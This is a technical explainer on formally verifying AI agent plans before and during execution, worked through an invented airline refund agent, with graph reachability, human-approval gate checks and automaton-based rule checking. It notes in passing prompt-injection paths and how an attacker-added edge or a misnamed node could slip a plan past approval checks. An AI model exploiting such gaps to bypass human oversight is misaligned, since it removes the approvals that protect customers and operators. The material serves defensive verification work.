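# Formal verification of AI agent plans: graph checks before execution, runtime invariants, and the limits of property-based testing

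## Agent plans, properties and three ways to check them

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove or disprove that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Hardware and software companies use it to find faults in circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. It has only recently been applied to AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, all from 2022 or later, on how to specify, verify and enforce agent behavior. An agent that can move money, delete files or send email can do irreversible damage, and a plan that reads well may still have a step in the wrong place.

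In this field, an *agent* is a language model that works on a task by choosing and making tool calls. A *tool call* is one request to an outside function, such as a booking database or a payment service, together with its arguments and result. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of tool calls in one execution. A *plan* is a description, fixed before execution, of which tool calls may happen, in what order and under what conditions. Dantas and colleagues define a plan more narrowly, as one finite list of actions. The broader definition allows branches, which an agent usually needs because the results of its tool calls aren't available before execution. A plan with branches therefore describes many possible traces.

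Many agents never write down a plan; the model picks each tool call after reading the result of the last one. But a developer can require a plan. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) describes an email assistant that must first produce a workflow in a restricted format, with named steps and a pointer from each step to the next. A separate program must accept the workflow before any of it runs.

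### An invented airline agent

Suppose a customer writes to an airline, "cancel my reservation and refund me". The airline's AI agent has six tools: it can look up a reservation, check its flown status (whether the customer has already taken the flight), cancel it, ask a human employee for approval, refund money and notify the customer. The airline sets four rules.

1. The agent may cancel a reservation only after a flown check on the same reservation has returned "not flown".
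2. A refund above $500 needs prior human approval.
3. A notice to the customer eventually follows every refund.
4. The total refunded never exceeds the amount paid.

Suppose the customer paid $620 for reservation R7. One possible trace is this:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up R7 | paid $620 |
| 2 | check flown status of R7 | not flown |
| 3 | cancel R7 | cancelled |
| 4 | ask a human about a $620 refund on R7 | approved |
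| 5 | refund $620 on R7 | paid out |
| 6 | notify the customer | sent |

The trace obeys all four rules. If steps 2 and 3 were swapped, it would break the first rule, even though the flown check would still return "not flown" and the customer would get the same amount of money. In that order, the cancellation would go through even if the customer had already flown.

A *specification* is the formal statement of the properties that a plan or trace must satisfy, such as the airline's four rules written in logical notation. Getting a specification right is harder than it looks. A trace with two refunds of $310 each on R7 and a notice at the end satisfies all four rules without any employee's approval. A checker will therefore pass it, although the airline presumably meant its $500 limit to apply to the sum. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, their lecture slides on verifying autonomous systems, Fisher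 and Dennis list "Have we asked all the right questions?" among the method's unresolved issues.

### Safety and liveness

The usual definition of satisfying a rule comes from work on concurrent programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, where each state after the first results from a single action on the previous one, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set. This definition applies directly to agents. A trace satisfies the rule "the total refunded never exceeds the amount paid" if it belongs to the set of traces for which the rule is true, and a plan satisfies the rule if every trace it permits does.

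In 1977, Lamport sorted properties into two kinds. A *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that some good thing eventually does. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) illustrates both with an elevator, which should arrive only at floors where somebody has called it (safety) and should eventually reach every floor where somebody has called it (liveness).

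In the exact version, P is a safety property if every execution σ that violates it has a finite beginning which no continuation can repair:

for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ, and β for any infinite continuation. There is always an identifiable point at which the bad thing happens. When an agent cancels a reservation whose flown status it never checked, that point is the cancel call, and no later check undoes it. For a liveness property the reverse holds, and no finite beginning α is beyond repair:

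for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

"A notice eventually follows every refund" has this form. An agent that refunded $620 an hour ago and has done nothing since has not yet broken the rule, because the notice may still come. The airline's other three rules are safety properties. The cap on the total refunded is also an *invariant*, a condition on the state that holds at the start and after every step.

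Safety and liveness properties call for different proofs, as Alpern and Schneider point out. A safety proof rests on an invariance argument, which shows that the condition holds at the start and that no permitted step can make it false. For the cap on refunds, only refund steps need checking, because only the refund tool changes the total. If the plan permits a refund only when the total so far plus the new amount stays within what the customer paid, the cap holds after any number of refunds. A liveness proof needs some quantity that falls with each step and cannot fall forever, such as the number of steps left before the notice. A plan that lets the agent repeat lookups without limit between the refund and the notice has no such quantity, so the proof fails. Many ordinary requirements combine safety and liveness. "Refund the customer, but only after cancelling" requires a refund, which is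 a liveness property, and forbids refunding before cancelling, which is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Their sequences are infinite, whereas an agent's run normally ends, so they treat a finished run as repeating its final state forever. *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties* (2025) restates the definitions for finite traces: if a trace satisfies a safety property, so does every beginning of it, and any finite trace is the beginning of some trace that satisfies a given liveness property. Once the airline agent has finished, the trace shows whether the notice went out. While the agent is still running, nobody can declare the notice rule broken. Nobody can declare it finally kept either, because another refund may follow. Some properties can be confirmed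 early, such as "the agent sends at least one notice". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses the established name *guarantee properties* for them. Adding a deadline can turn the notice rule into a safety property. For example, "one of the next two calls after a refund must be a notice" is violated as soon as the second call is also something else.

The agent literature uses "safety property" more loosely. Dantas and colleagues apply the term to any formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, so the notice rule would count. A claim to have verified an agent's "safety properties" may therefore cover more than a guarantee that bad things never happen, or something different.

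### Sound checks and false alarms

A check can err by passing a plan that can violate the property or by rejecting a plan that cannot. A *sound check* never makes the first error, provided its stated assumptions hold. For the cancellation rule, a sound check could follow every path from the start of the plan to a cancel call and reject the plan if any path lacks a "not flown" result for the same reservation. Soundness alone does not make a check useful, since a program that rejects every plan is also sound.

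Sound checks usually produce some *false alarms*, which are reported violations that no real execution can produce. Suppose the airline's plan compares the refund with $500 twice, first to decide whether to ask a human and later to choose a payment channel. A check that ignores amounts will include an impossible path, on which the refund is below $500 at the first comparison and above it at the second, and will report a large refund without approval. An engineer could suppress the alarm by having the check skip paths that look odd, but the check would then be sound only if every skipped path is impossible.

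Filters on a running model also raise false alarms. Meijer criticizes guardrails, which screen a model's responses as it produces them, because some flag harmless output when it matches a fixed list of forbidden words.

### Static checks, runtime monitors and tests

The airline can check its rules before the agent acts, while it acts, or on trial runs.

A *static check* examines the plan before the agent calls any tool, and it covers all paths through a model of the agent. It needs a complete plan. Dantas and colleagues classed 15 of their 38 studies as pre-execution checks and found that most of those require a finite workflow graph, fixed in advance. If an agent improvises each call, a static check can establish little unless a surrounding program limits the order of calls. The check also needs rules in formal notation, a model that includes everything the agent can do, and assumptions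 about the tools. If the flown-status tool returns yesterday's data, an agent can follow a plan that passed the check and still cancel a used ticket. Fisher and Dennis explicitly accept this limit. They verify what an autonomous system chooses to do given its beliefs, but guarantee nothing about the world it acts on.

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks each proposed tool call during execution and can block it. It covers only the current execution and needs neither a plan nor a model of how the language model chooses its actions. It does need a rule that can be decided from the calls so far, a reliable record of those calls, and *complete mediation*, which means that every action with an outside effect must pass through the monitor. If the agent can reach the payment service by another route, the monitor's record of the total refunded can be wrong.

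A monitor also cannot check calls that the agent has not yet generated. It may correctly allow the cancellation of R7 and then block the $620 refund because nobody has approved it, which leaves the customer with neither a seat nor the money. Meijer makes a similar objection with his email assistant, which has already fetched and processed private mail by the time a monitor stops the forbidden outgoing message. He concludes that real security has to come from proof before execution. That seems too strong, since monitors can still prevent the blocked call, and Meijer allows that some checks have to wait until the program runs. His example is array indexing in Java and .NET, where a verifier inspects the code before it runs but the running system checks that each index lies within the array. The refund cap is similar, because the plan can include the comparison but the numbers exist only once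 the lookup has returned.

A *test* runs the agent on selected inputs, usually against simulated tools, then inspects the traces. It covers only the sampled executions. The tester needs a safe way to run the agent, a source of inputs (a *property-based test* generates them automatically) and a program that can tell whether a finished trace obeyed the rules. An important advantage is that the tester doesn't need a model of the agent, because the test runs the real language model. But testing a thousand simulated customers with reservations under $500 does not show whether the agent seeks approval for larger refunds. Meijer repeats the maxim that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and adds that a language model is stochastic, so its behaviour in an evaluation may not recur in production. Judging how much confidence a long run of passes justifies requires statistics.

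### Where the methods come from

*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the logic of programs to three papers, by Turing (1949), Floyd (1967) and Hoare (1969). Hoare's paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it completes. P is the precondition and R the result, and together they are what engineers now call a *contract*. For the airline's cancel tool, P might be "the flown status of this reservation is 'not flown'" and R "the reservation is cancelled". The notation guarantees nothing if Q never finishes, so it was a poor fit for operating systems, for which "halting is rather an abnormal situation" (Pnueli, 1977). Pnueli's paper, *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed reasoning about order in time instead. It reduced the prevailing notions of correctness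 to two: invariance, a condition that holds throughout (the cap on refunds), and eventuality, a request that at some point gets its response (the notice after a refund). A support agent that serves one customer after another is more like an operating system than a program that runs once and ends.

People still had to construct the proofs by hand, and for large programs this was too hard. In the early 1980s Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and independently Queille and Sifakis in France, replaced the proof with a search. Model checking explores a finite graph of the system's states exhaustively and either confirms a temporal-logic formula or, in most tools, returns a counterexample, an execution that shows how the formula fails (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009, *Model Checking*). The number of states remains a difficulty, since an n-bit counter alone has 2ⁿ. Workflows in business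 software are more like agent plans. *Verification of Workflow Nets* (van der Aalst, 1997) analysed office procedures such as handling an insurance claim, in which staff check the policy and contact the garage, in either order, and then pay or send a rejection. It called a procedure *sound* if every case can always still finish, no work is left pending when it does, and every task can be reached by some route. Here *sound* describes the procedure, whereas in "a sound check" it describes the checker. Faults are common in plans that people draw. *Soundness of Workflow Nets* (van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues) cites an analysis of more than 2000 process models in which at least 10 percent had errors, typically cases that get stuck. Van der Aalst's method leaves out the data of each case and treats every choice as open, so it can establish that a payment never precedes the policy check, but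 not that the amount is right.

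## How a plan is represented as a graph

A checker can use only what a plan's format records, so anyone who wants to check an agent's plan has to decide how much detail to keep, as van der Aalst did for office procedures. Formats range from a plain list of steps to a full program. Richer formats can express more of the airline's rules but are harder to check.

### A flat list of steps

The simplest plan is a list of steps, such as "look up R7, check its flown status, cancel it". *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning assistant for everyday users that works with such lists. GPT-4 drafts a plan, such as a schedule for cooking a dinner. It also translates the user's requirements into temporal logic, using templates for common rules such as "A must come before B". The user sees each rule in English and either confirms it or asks for another attempt. A model checker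 then lists any confirmed rules that the plan breaks, and GPT-4 redrafts the plan. If the plan still breaks a rule after three rounds, the user has to adjust the rules.

Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions of it. They rated the full version above a bare language model for quality of output, usefulness and satisfaction, but not significantly higher for ease of use. The study did not measure how often the plans were correct. Without the step for confirming rules, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules and they couldn't correct it. Users can set a rule's strictness below 100%. The system then checks a random sample of the rules, in which the less strict ones are less likely to appear, so a plan that breaks a rule may still pass because the system skipped that rule.

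A plan written as a list has no branches, so it describes only one trace and assumes that every tool returns the expected answer. For example, an airline could write "check flown status, then cancel". The steps are in the right order, but the list can't specify what the agent should do if the customer has already flown.

### A workflow graph

A graph can include the other answers. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, a tool for checking agent workflows, define a workflow graph as

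G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v₀, V_f)

V is a finite set of nodes, which are the steps, and E ⊆ V × V is the set of directed edges, which are the permitted moves between steps. κ_V assigns each node one of eight kinds: entry, exit, tool, LLM (a call to the language model), router (a choice between branches), human (such as an approval), subgraph (a nested workflow) or passthrough. κ_E assigns each edge one of four kinds: direct, conditional, parallel or loop. T lists the tools that each tool node can call. v₀ is the single entry node, and V_f is the set of exit nodes.

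The airline's plan has ten nodes and twelve edges:

| Node | Kind | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| start | entry | look up |
| look up | tool | check flown status |
| check flown status | tool | flown? |
| flown? | router | cancel, if "not flown"; notify, if flown |
| cancel | tool | above $500? |
| above $500? | router | ask a human, if yes; refund, if no |
| ask a human | human | refund, if approved; notify, if refused |
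| refund | tool | notify |
| notify | tool | end |
| end | exit | none |

Four paths lead from start to end. On one, the agent cancels the reservation, the employee refuses the refund, and the customer receives only a notice. That path breaks none of the airline's four rules, but a designer who saw it would probably move the approval ahead of the cancellation. A list based on the successful trace would not show the problem.

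Agentproof's graph definition does not include the conditions in the last column. It only labels the edge from "flown?" to cancel as conditional. T names the refund tool but not the reservation or the amount. The graph can therefore express that a flown check comes before every cancellation, but not that the check returned "not flown" or concerned the same reservation. A path also follows only one branch of a parallel split. If the agent issued the refund and the notice in parallel, either could come first in the real trace, but no path through the graph would contain both.

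Other graphs include more information. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026), edges carry data, and the graph has *channels*, named slots of shared state with a rule for merging simultaneous writes. To find places where text from a prompt can reach a tool, *AgentFlow* (2026) adds nodes for prompts, models and memory, and edges for data flow between them. It reports 238 such risks in real agent programs.

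### A guarded transition system

A checker can verify the airline's first two rules in full only if the plan includes the conditions. In a *guarded transition system*, the nodes are stages of the procedure, and each edge carries at most one tool call. An edge may also have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may take the edge. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses this format for plans that a language model writes. Variables in the plan store the results of earlier calls so that later guards and arguments can refer to them. The plan ends in an *accepting* state if the agent has completed the task and in a *halting* state if the agent cannot safely continue.

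In this format, the airline's choice after the flown check on reservation *rid* could read:

- from *checked*, if flown = false: call cancel(*rid*), go to *cancelled*
- from *checked*, if flown = true: call notify(*rid*), go to *refused*

The flown check and the cancellation use the same variable *rid*, so the plan now shows that they apply to the same reservation. A guard on the refund, "amount ≤ 500 or approved = true", expresses the second rule. For choices that no simple condition captures, such as picking a suitable flight, the plan can call the language model and state a condition its answer must meet.

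A plan can also call another plan as if it were a tool. He et al. keep a library of plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. On their airline tasks, the library reduced the median size of a new plan from 11 states to 8.

Soteria's main restriction is that it rejects any plan with a cycle, because its proof method has to work through the states in order. A plan can repeat an action for each item in a list, but it cannot repeat a question every hour until an employee answers.

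### A plan written as a program

Ordinary code has no such restriction. In *LACUNA* (2026), a programmer leaves a gap in a Scala program and specifies the type of value that must fill it. While the program runs, a language model writes code for the gap, and the compiler checks that code against the surrounding program before any of it runs. The compiler will reject code that returns text where the program needs a number, or that uses a function unavailable at that point. It won't normally detect that the code cancels a reservation before checking whether the flight has been flown. A programmer could prevent this by making the cancel function require a value that only a successful flown check can produce.

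*CaMeLoT* (2026) starts from plans that CaMeL generates as code. CaMeL is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. CaMeLoT translates each plan into a finite-state transition system, a graph whose labels record the tool calls and where their data came from. A model checker then verifies this graph against temporal rules before any tool runs.

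That translation cannot work exactly for all code, because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever reach a particular call. Some designers therefore restrict the language. The plans in *SPA* (2026) are small JSON documents that can read, extract, branch, iterate, act and report. They allow no arbitrary computation in conditions and no expressions in the arguments of tool calls. An airline refunding half of what a customer paid couldn't write "amount / 2" in the refund call, and would need a tool that returns the figure. These restrictions make plans clumsier to write, but they let a checker decide whether a plan is safe without running it.

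### Where the graph comes from

A developer can write the graph by hand. In LangChain's LangGraph framework, the developer adds nodes and edges in code, including conditional edges that choose the next node during execution. LangChain says most graphs need nothing else. One exception is a step that must run once per item when the number of items is known only at runtime. A fixed graph can show that step but not how many times it will run.

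Other frameworks leave the graph implicit. In CrewAI it follows from a list of tasks, in AutoGen from the order in which several agents take turns, and in Google's ADK from the way agents sit inside one another. A program known as an *extractor* then has to reconstruct the graph. Xavier and colleagues call an extraction *correct* if it meets three conditions:

- Every node in the graph corresponds to a step in the workflow, so the extractor has invented none.
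- Every step in the workflow appears as a node, so none is missing.
- The graph has an edge from one node to another exactly when the workflow permits that move.

Suppose the airline's code lets the agent go straight from the lookup to the cancellation. If the extractor misses that edge, a check can pass a plan that cancels without a flown check. An invented edge usually causes a false alarm instead, but it can also hide a fault. If the notify step had no way to continue, an invented edge from it to the end would make the plan appear able to finish. LangGraph's drawings can contain many invented edges. *add_conditional_edges*, a page in LangChain's reference manual for the framework, warns that a conditional edge is drawn as if it could lead to any node unless the developer declares the possible destinations. A check based on such a drawing would raise false alarms about the order of steps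 and could miss dead ends.

Xavier and colleagues tested their extractors on 27 examples: five for LangGraph, seven each for CrewAI and AutoGen, and eight for ADK. The extracted graphs matched their hand-annotated graphs in every node and edge. However, the examples were stubs, simplified stand-ins for real framework objects, and nobody has yet measured how the extractors perform on the variety of code that developers write.

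The three conditions also don't require the *kind* of each node to be right, which is where the LangGraph extractor is weakest. It recognizes human approval by the word "human" in a node's name. If a developer names the approval step "manager_signoff", the extractor treats it as a call to the language model, and a check for human approval raises a false alarm. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because a language-model step named "humanize_reply" would presumably count as a human step, and the check could then pass a plan without any approval. Xavier and colleagues intend to replace the name matching with LangGraph's own markers for pausing a workflow. They consider explicit labels from developers the most reliable solution, though developers would have to adopt them.

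The language model can also write a new graph for each task, as in Soteria and SPA. This avoids extraction, because the plan is in a checkable format from the start. But the graph describes the agent's planned actions, so a proof about it covers the agent's real calls only if the agent follows the plan.

### Translating a plan from ordinary language

If the plan exists only as English text, a translator has to build the graph. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, used a language model for this. Its output is a *Kripke structure*, a standard kind of model in model checking:

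K = (S, S₀, R, L)

A Kripke structure has four parts: S is a finite set of states, S₀ contains the possible starting states, R contains the permitted moves between states, and L gives the facts that are true in each state. The language model turns each fact in the text into a true-or-false variable and sets its starting value. Each action becomes an update to these variables that takes effect only if the action's preconditions hold. A Kripke structure can branch, but the plans in this study were lists of actions, so a stage counter steps through them in order. The goal becomes the formula F(goal), "the goal is eventually true", and the model checker NuSMV then determines whether the plan reaches its goal.

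Ramani and colleagues tested the method on PlanBench, a set of planning problems, which they simplified to judging whether a given plan is valid. With GPT-5 as translator, the F1 score was 96.3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of plans judged valid that are valid) and recall (the share of valid plans that are judged valid). The score excludes the 6.87% of cases in which errors in GPT-5's output prevented NuSMV from returning a result. If those cases count as mistakes, accuracy falls from 95.9% to about 89%. With the older GPT-4o, 35% of outputs were unusable, and the F1 score on the rest was 51%.

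GPT-5 did better without the formal model. When asked directly whether each plan was valid, it had an F1 of 99.65% and took about a third of the time. Ramani and colleagues point out that a direct judgment carries no formal guarantee, but NuSMV's guarantee is about the translated model and applies to the original plan only if the translation is faithful.

A model is well-formed if NuSMV can parse it, and faithful if it describes the plan. Suppose a translator gives the airline's variable *flown* the starting value "false" and never lets it change. NuSMV would accept the model and prove that the agent never cancels a used ticket, because no ticket in the model is ever used. Ramani and colleagues found that some of the models GPT-5 generated passed verification without fully reflecting the intent of the plan. The F1 score does not measure how often this happened, since it compares only the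 final verdicts, and an unfaithful model can still produce the correct verdict.

Translating rules into formulas can also introduce errors. For the instruction not to cook meatballs until the ingredients are mixed, Lee and colleagues give the formula G(¬brown U mix). The part in brackets means "no browning until mixing", and G means "at every moment". If each word is true only while its step is happening, the formula is too strict, because it requires mixing to be happening at the moment of browning. It therefore rejects the correct recipe, which is to mix and then brown. Without the G, the formula would work. A user who reads only the English version could easily miss this. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, had the correct meaning.

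Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026), in *SIGIL*, make translations easier to inspect. They start from *skills*, which are written instructions for procedures that an agent should follow, such as handling medical data. A language model turns each skill into an intermediate representation:

A = ⟨I, E, C, K, B, P⟩

I contains the instructions, E the control flow between them, and C the typed values that pass from one to another. K attaches background knowledge to the instructions that need it, and B connects instructions to real tools. P links each requirement to the passage in the skill it came from and to the part of the graph that implements it, so a reviewer can compare the two. Fixed rules then turn the graph into a program, without further interpretation by a language model. SIGIL checks the graph before this step, but Dantanarayana and colleagues state that the structural checks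 establish only that the graph is internally consistent, not that it interprets the skill correctly.

Across 11 skills, Claude Opus 5 built 83.7% of the mandatory requirements into the graph's structure and left the rest as written instructions for the model that runs the program. GPT-5.6-Sol built in 72.3% and omitted 2.5% altogether. GPT-5 classified the requirements, so these figures may contain errors. Even a requirement in the structure may guarantee only that the program asks a language model a question, not that the answer is right. A static check of the graph can establish nothing about requirements left out of the structure.

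### An agent that chooses each call after the last result

An agent that chooses every call at runtime can still be represented as a graph. The airline agent's graph has nine nodes: an entry, a model node, six tools and an exit. Its fourteen edges run from the entry to the model, from the model to each tool and back, and from the model to the exit.

This graph permits every sequence of tool calls. If the agent calls each of the six tools once, half of the 720 possible orders put the cancellation before the flown check. The shortest violation, start → model → cancel → model → end, contains only one tool call. A sound static check of the first rule must therefore reject the graph. The developer may have told the model to check the flown status first, and the model may nearly always do so, but no edge or guard in the graph enforces that instruction. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*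 points out that an agent that relies purely on free-form prompting may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition.

The graph can still support simpler rules about which tools an agent can reach. If the graph is correct and has no edge to the refund tool, the agent cannot issue refunds. This check works only if tools appear as nodes. In Agentproof's definition, only tool nodes can list tools, and one of its examples, an AutoGen workflow for approving changes, has six nodes and no tool nodes. If an extractor drew the airline's whole agent as one model node, a search for a path to the cancel tool would find nothing, and the plan would pass.

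One remedy is to add guards, so that the program running the agent records every flown check and allows a cancellation only after a "not flown" result for the same reservation. In a graph without data, a developer could approximate this with two model nodes, one for before the check and one for after it, where only the second has an edge to cancel. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of model nodes, so ten facts need 1,024. Such a graph can't track a separate fact for every reservation if the number of reservations isn't known in advance. With either approach, the program must enforce the restriction, because adding it to the graph alone doesn't change what the agent can do.

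Another remedy is for the model to write a new, short plan for the remaining steps once the lookup shows that R7 cost $620. A checker can then examine that plan before the agent cancels anything.

A developer can also limit improvisation to one part of the graph. SIGIL's DELEGATE instruction hands a limited subtask to an agent that chooses its own steps from a declared set of tools. If the airline's agent could use only the lookup and the flown check in that part, it could call them in any order without harm. The calls that cancel reservations and pay out money would stay in the fixed part, where a static check can establish their order.

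## Checking every path through the graph

When a plan fixes the order of its steps in a graph, a program can check that order without running the agent. Some rules depend only on the graph's shape, such as whether the agent can get stuck or can reach the refund tool without going through a human. Others depend on the order of calls along each path. The algorithms for checking both are old and fast. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that Agentproof's algorithms are standard and that a short script could find, for example, every step with no way out. Their contribution is running these algorithms on graphs extracted automatically from four agent frameworks.

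### Reachability and dead ends

Most shape checks rely on *forward reachability*. The checker starts with a set that contains only the entry node. It adds every node that has an edge coming from a node in the set, and repeats this until there are no new nodes to add. The set then contains exactly the nodes reachable from the entry. The checker looks at each edge once, so its running time is proportional to |V| + |E|. On the airline's graph, the set grows from start through the lookup and the flown check to the router "flown?", then to cancel and notify, and finally includes all ten nodes.

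Agentproof uses this procedure to confirm that every exit is reachable. A node outside the reachable set can never run, usually because somebody forgot an edge. Frameworks may not catch this. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* reproduces a LangGraph example in which a developer registered a step but never connected it, and the workflow compiled without an error.

*Backward reachability* runs the same procedure from the exits, following edges in reverse, to find every node from which an exit is reachable. If a node is in the forward set but not in the backward set, the agent can reach it but can never finish from there. The same paper gives a LangGraph workflow with three steps, research, analyze and verify, in which verify always leads back to analyze. LangGraph compiles it, but a backward search from the end finds only the end itself, because no edge leads there, so all three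 steps are traps. According to the paper, a loop of this kind cost $47,000 in a single run that should have cost less than $50. Van der Aalst's requirement for office procedures, that every case must always be able to finish, rules out the same fault.

A *dead end* is a node that has no outgoing edge and is not an exit. Xavier and colleagues describe an email assistant whose developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent messages go out, but normal-priority messages stop silently at the draft. When a check fails, Agentproof prints a *witness*, a path from the entry to the fault. In this example, the witness is start → classify → router → normal_handler → draft_response.

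A workflow can pass the backward check and still run forever. Suppose the developer repairs the research workflow by adding an edge from verify to the end, which the agent takes once the language model judges the analysis good enough. Every node now has a path to the end, so the check passes. But if the model never does, the agent repeats the loop forever. The check shows only that the end is always reachable. Stopping is a liveness property, and proving it here would take something like a counter that allows at most five rounds. A graph without cycles needs no counter, because no path can visit more nodes than the graph has, although each step must still return.

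### Gate coverage

Many organisations want a human to approve an agent's riskier actions. Agentproof has two checks for this. The *existence* check tests whether the graph contains any human node. The optional *coverage* check is much stronger because it tests whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human node.

For the coverage check, the program deletes all human nodes and their edges, then runs forward reachability on the remaining graph. If the sensitive tool is still reachable, at least one path leads to it without going through a human node. If it isn't, every path to the tool in the original graph goes through at least one human node, because a path without one would still be there after the deletion.

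Suppose the airline wants a human to approve every refund, whatever the amount. Cancel then leads directly to "ask a human", which leads to refund after a yes and to notify after a no. With "ask a human" deleted, the search reaches start, look up, check flown status, "flown?", cancel, notify and end, but not refund, so the plan passes.

Now a developer adds an edge from cancel to refund, so that customers whose flights the airline itself called off needn't wait for an employee. The search reaches the refund tool, and the check fails with the witness

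start → look up → check flown status → flown? → cancel → refund

The existence check still passes because "ask a human" is still in the graph, and it would pass even if no edge led to that node. Under the definitions Xavier and colleagues published, a graph can meet all six of Agentproof's standard conditions even if its only approval step has an edge to the refund tool and no edge leading in. They also consider an attacker who deliberately adds a bypass, such as through a shared library of workflows. They know of no such attack and haven't tested whether a skilled attacker could get a harmful graph past the checks.

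Coverage is a much stronger check than existence, but it doesn't prove that a human approved the refund. The check doesn't depend on the employee's answer, so a plan passes even if both yes and no lead to the refund. It also doesn't depend on what the employee was asked. If an employee confirms the customer's email address at the start, that step counts as a gate for everything after it. And if the plan lets the agent return from notify to refund, a single approval is enough for any number of refunds.

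The airline's actual rule requires approval only above $500, so the coverage check raises a false alarm. The graph has an edge from "above $500?" straight to refund that remains after the deletion, and the check reports it even though only refunds of $500 or less take it. One remedy is a checker that can reason about the amount, which requires conditions on data in the plan. The airline could also split the refund tool into one that refuses anything above $500 and one without a limit. Only the unlimited tool would then count as sensitive, and every path to it would go through the employee. This works as long as the limited tool actually refuses larger amounts.

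### Searching a graph and a rule together

To check order, the program first turns the rule into a *finite automaton*, a small machine that reads the events of a trace one by one and remembers only what matters for the rule. An automaton for "no cancellation before a flown check" has three states:

- *unchecked*, where it starts. A flown check moves it to *checked*, and a cancellation moves it to *violated*.
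- *checked*, where it stays whatever happens next.
- *violated*, where it also stays.

The automaton follows only the order of the calls, because Agentproof's graph carries no data.

The program then searches the *product*, the set of all pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. For each pair, it feeds the node's event to the automaton and combines the resulting state with every node that can come next. It skips pairs it has already examined. If the automaton enters *violated*, some path breaks the rule.

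Suppose the airline's code contains an extra edge from look up to cancel. The search then runs as follows:

| Pair | Event at the node | Automaton state afterwards | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start, unchecked) | none | unchecked | (look up, unchecked) |
| (look up, unchecked) | lookup | unchecked | (check flown status, unchecked) and (cancel, unchecked) |
| (check flown status, unchecked) | flown check | checked | (flown?, checked) |
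| (cancel, unchecked) | cancellation | violated | none, since the rule is broken |

Tracing the pairs backwards gives the witness start → look up → cancel. The correct route also reaches the cancel node, but as a different pair, (cancel, checked). The search has to track pairs because a program that tracked only nodes could reach cancel by the correct route first, mark it as done and never examine the shortcut. Without the extra edge, the search visits ten pairs, one for each node.

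The method takes little compute because it examines each pair of node and automaton state at most once, instead of listing every path. When two paths reach the same node with the automaton in the same state, everything that can happen afterwards is the same for both, so one examination covers them. Suppose a plan has 20 yes-or-no routers in a row, where each branch contains one step and the two branches then rejoin. It has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths but only 62 nodes, including the entry and the exit, so a three-state automaton gives at most 3 × 62 = 186 pairs. Adding a loop back to an earlier node makes the number of paths infinite, but there are still at most 186 pairs.

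The automaton can become large. In Agentproof, a rule with a deadline of k steps needs k + 2 states, and joining two rules with "and" or "or" multiplies their sizes. Fifteen three-state rules joined into one could need 3¹⁵ states, which is more than 14 million. For rules joined with "and", the checker can avoid this by checking each rule separately, because a plan obeys "A and B" exactly when it obeys A and obeys B. For the plan above, the fifteen separate searches would cover at most 2,790 pairs in total. This doesn't work for "or", because if some paths obey only A and the rest obey only B, the plan obeys "A or B" but fails both separate checks.

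### Response and precedence

Agentproof has a small language for writing such rules, with seven forms:

| Form | Meaning given by Xavier and colleagues |
|---|---|
| G !a | a never occurs |
| a → F b | after a, b must follow before a recurs |
| a U b | a holds on every step until b occurs |
| a → F[≤k] b | after a, b must follow within k steps |
| a → F b → F c | after a, b and then c must follow before a recurs |
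| (A) AND (B) | both rules hold |
| (A) OR (B) | at least one rule holds |

The airline's third rule, that a notice eventually follows every refund, looks like a case of the second form, "refund → F notify". In the automaton that Xavier and colleagues print for this form, a refund moves the state from *idle* to *waiting*, and a notice moves it back to *idle*. Only another refund during *waiting* moves it to *violated*. If the airline's plan went from refund straight to the end, no path would contain a second refund, so the automaton would finish in *waiting* and the check would pass a plan that never notifies a refunded customer.

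The paper's proof does not cover this case. According to the proof, b follows every occurrence of a if the automaton never reaches *violated*, but this is false for the last a in a trace. Xavier and colleagues make the same claim on Agentproof's package page, where they explain a rule of this form as "fetch must be followed by validate".

In another respect, the automaton is stricter than the usual definition, which lets one notice answer several earlier refunds. Two refunds followed by a single notice satisfy that definition, but the automaton reports a violation at the second refund.

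Requiring approval before an action takes a different kind of rule. One of Agentproof's example policies is meant to ensure that every software deployment is approved. Xavier and colleagues derive it from SOC 2, a set of auditing criteria for service companies, and write it as "deploy → F approve". But F means "eventually", so an approval that comes after the deployment satisfies the policy.

The difference is between *response* and *precedence*. Response means that every deployment has an approval somewhere after it. Precedence means that no deployment comes before the first approval. As a formula, precedence is

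(¬deploy U approve) ∨ G ¬deploy

The first half requires that nobody deploys until an approval occurs, and the second half admits traces without any deployment. Five short traces show how far apart these rules are:

| Trace | Agentproof's printed automaton | Response | Precedence |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve, deploy | passes | fails | passes |
| deploy, approve | passes | passes | fails |
| deploy | passes | fails | fails |
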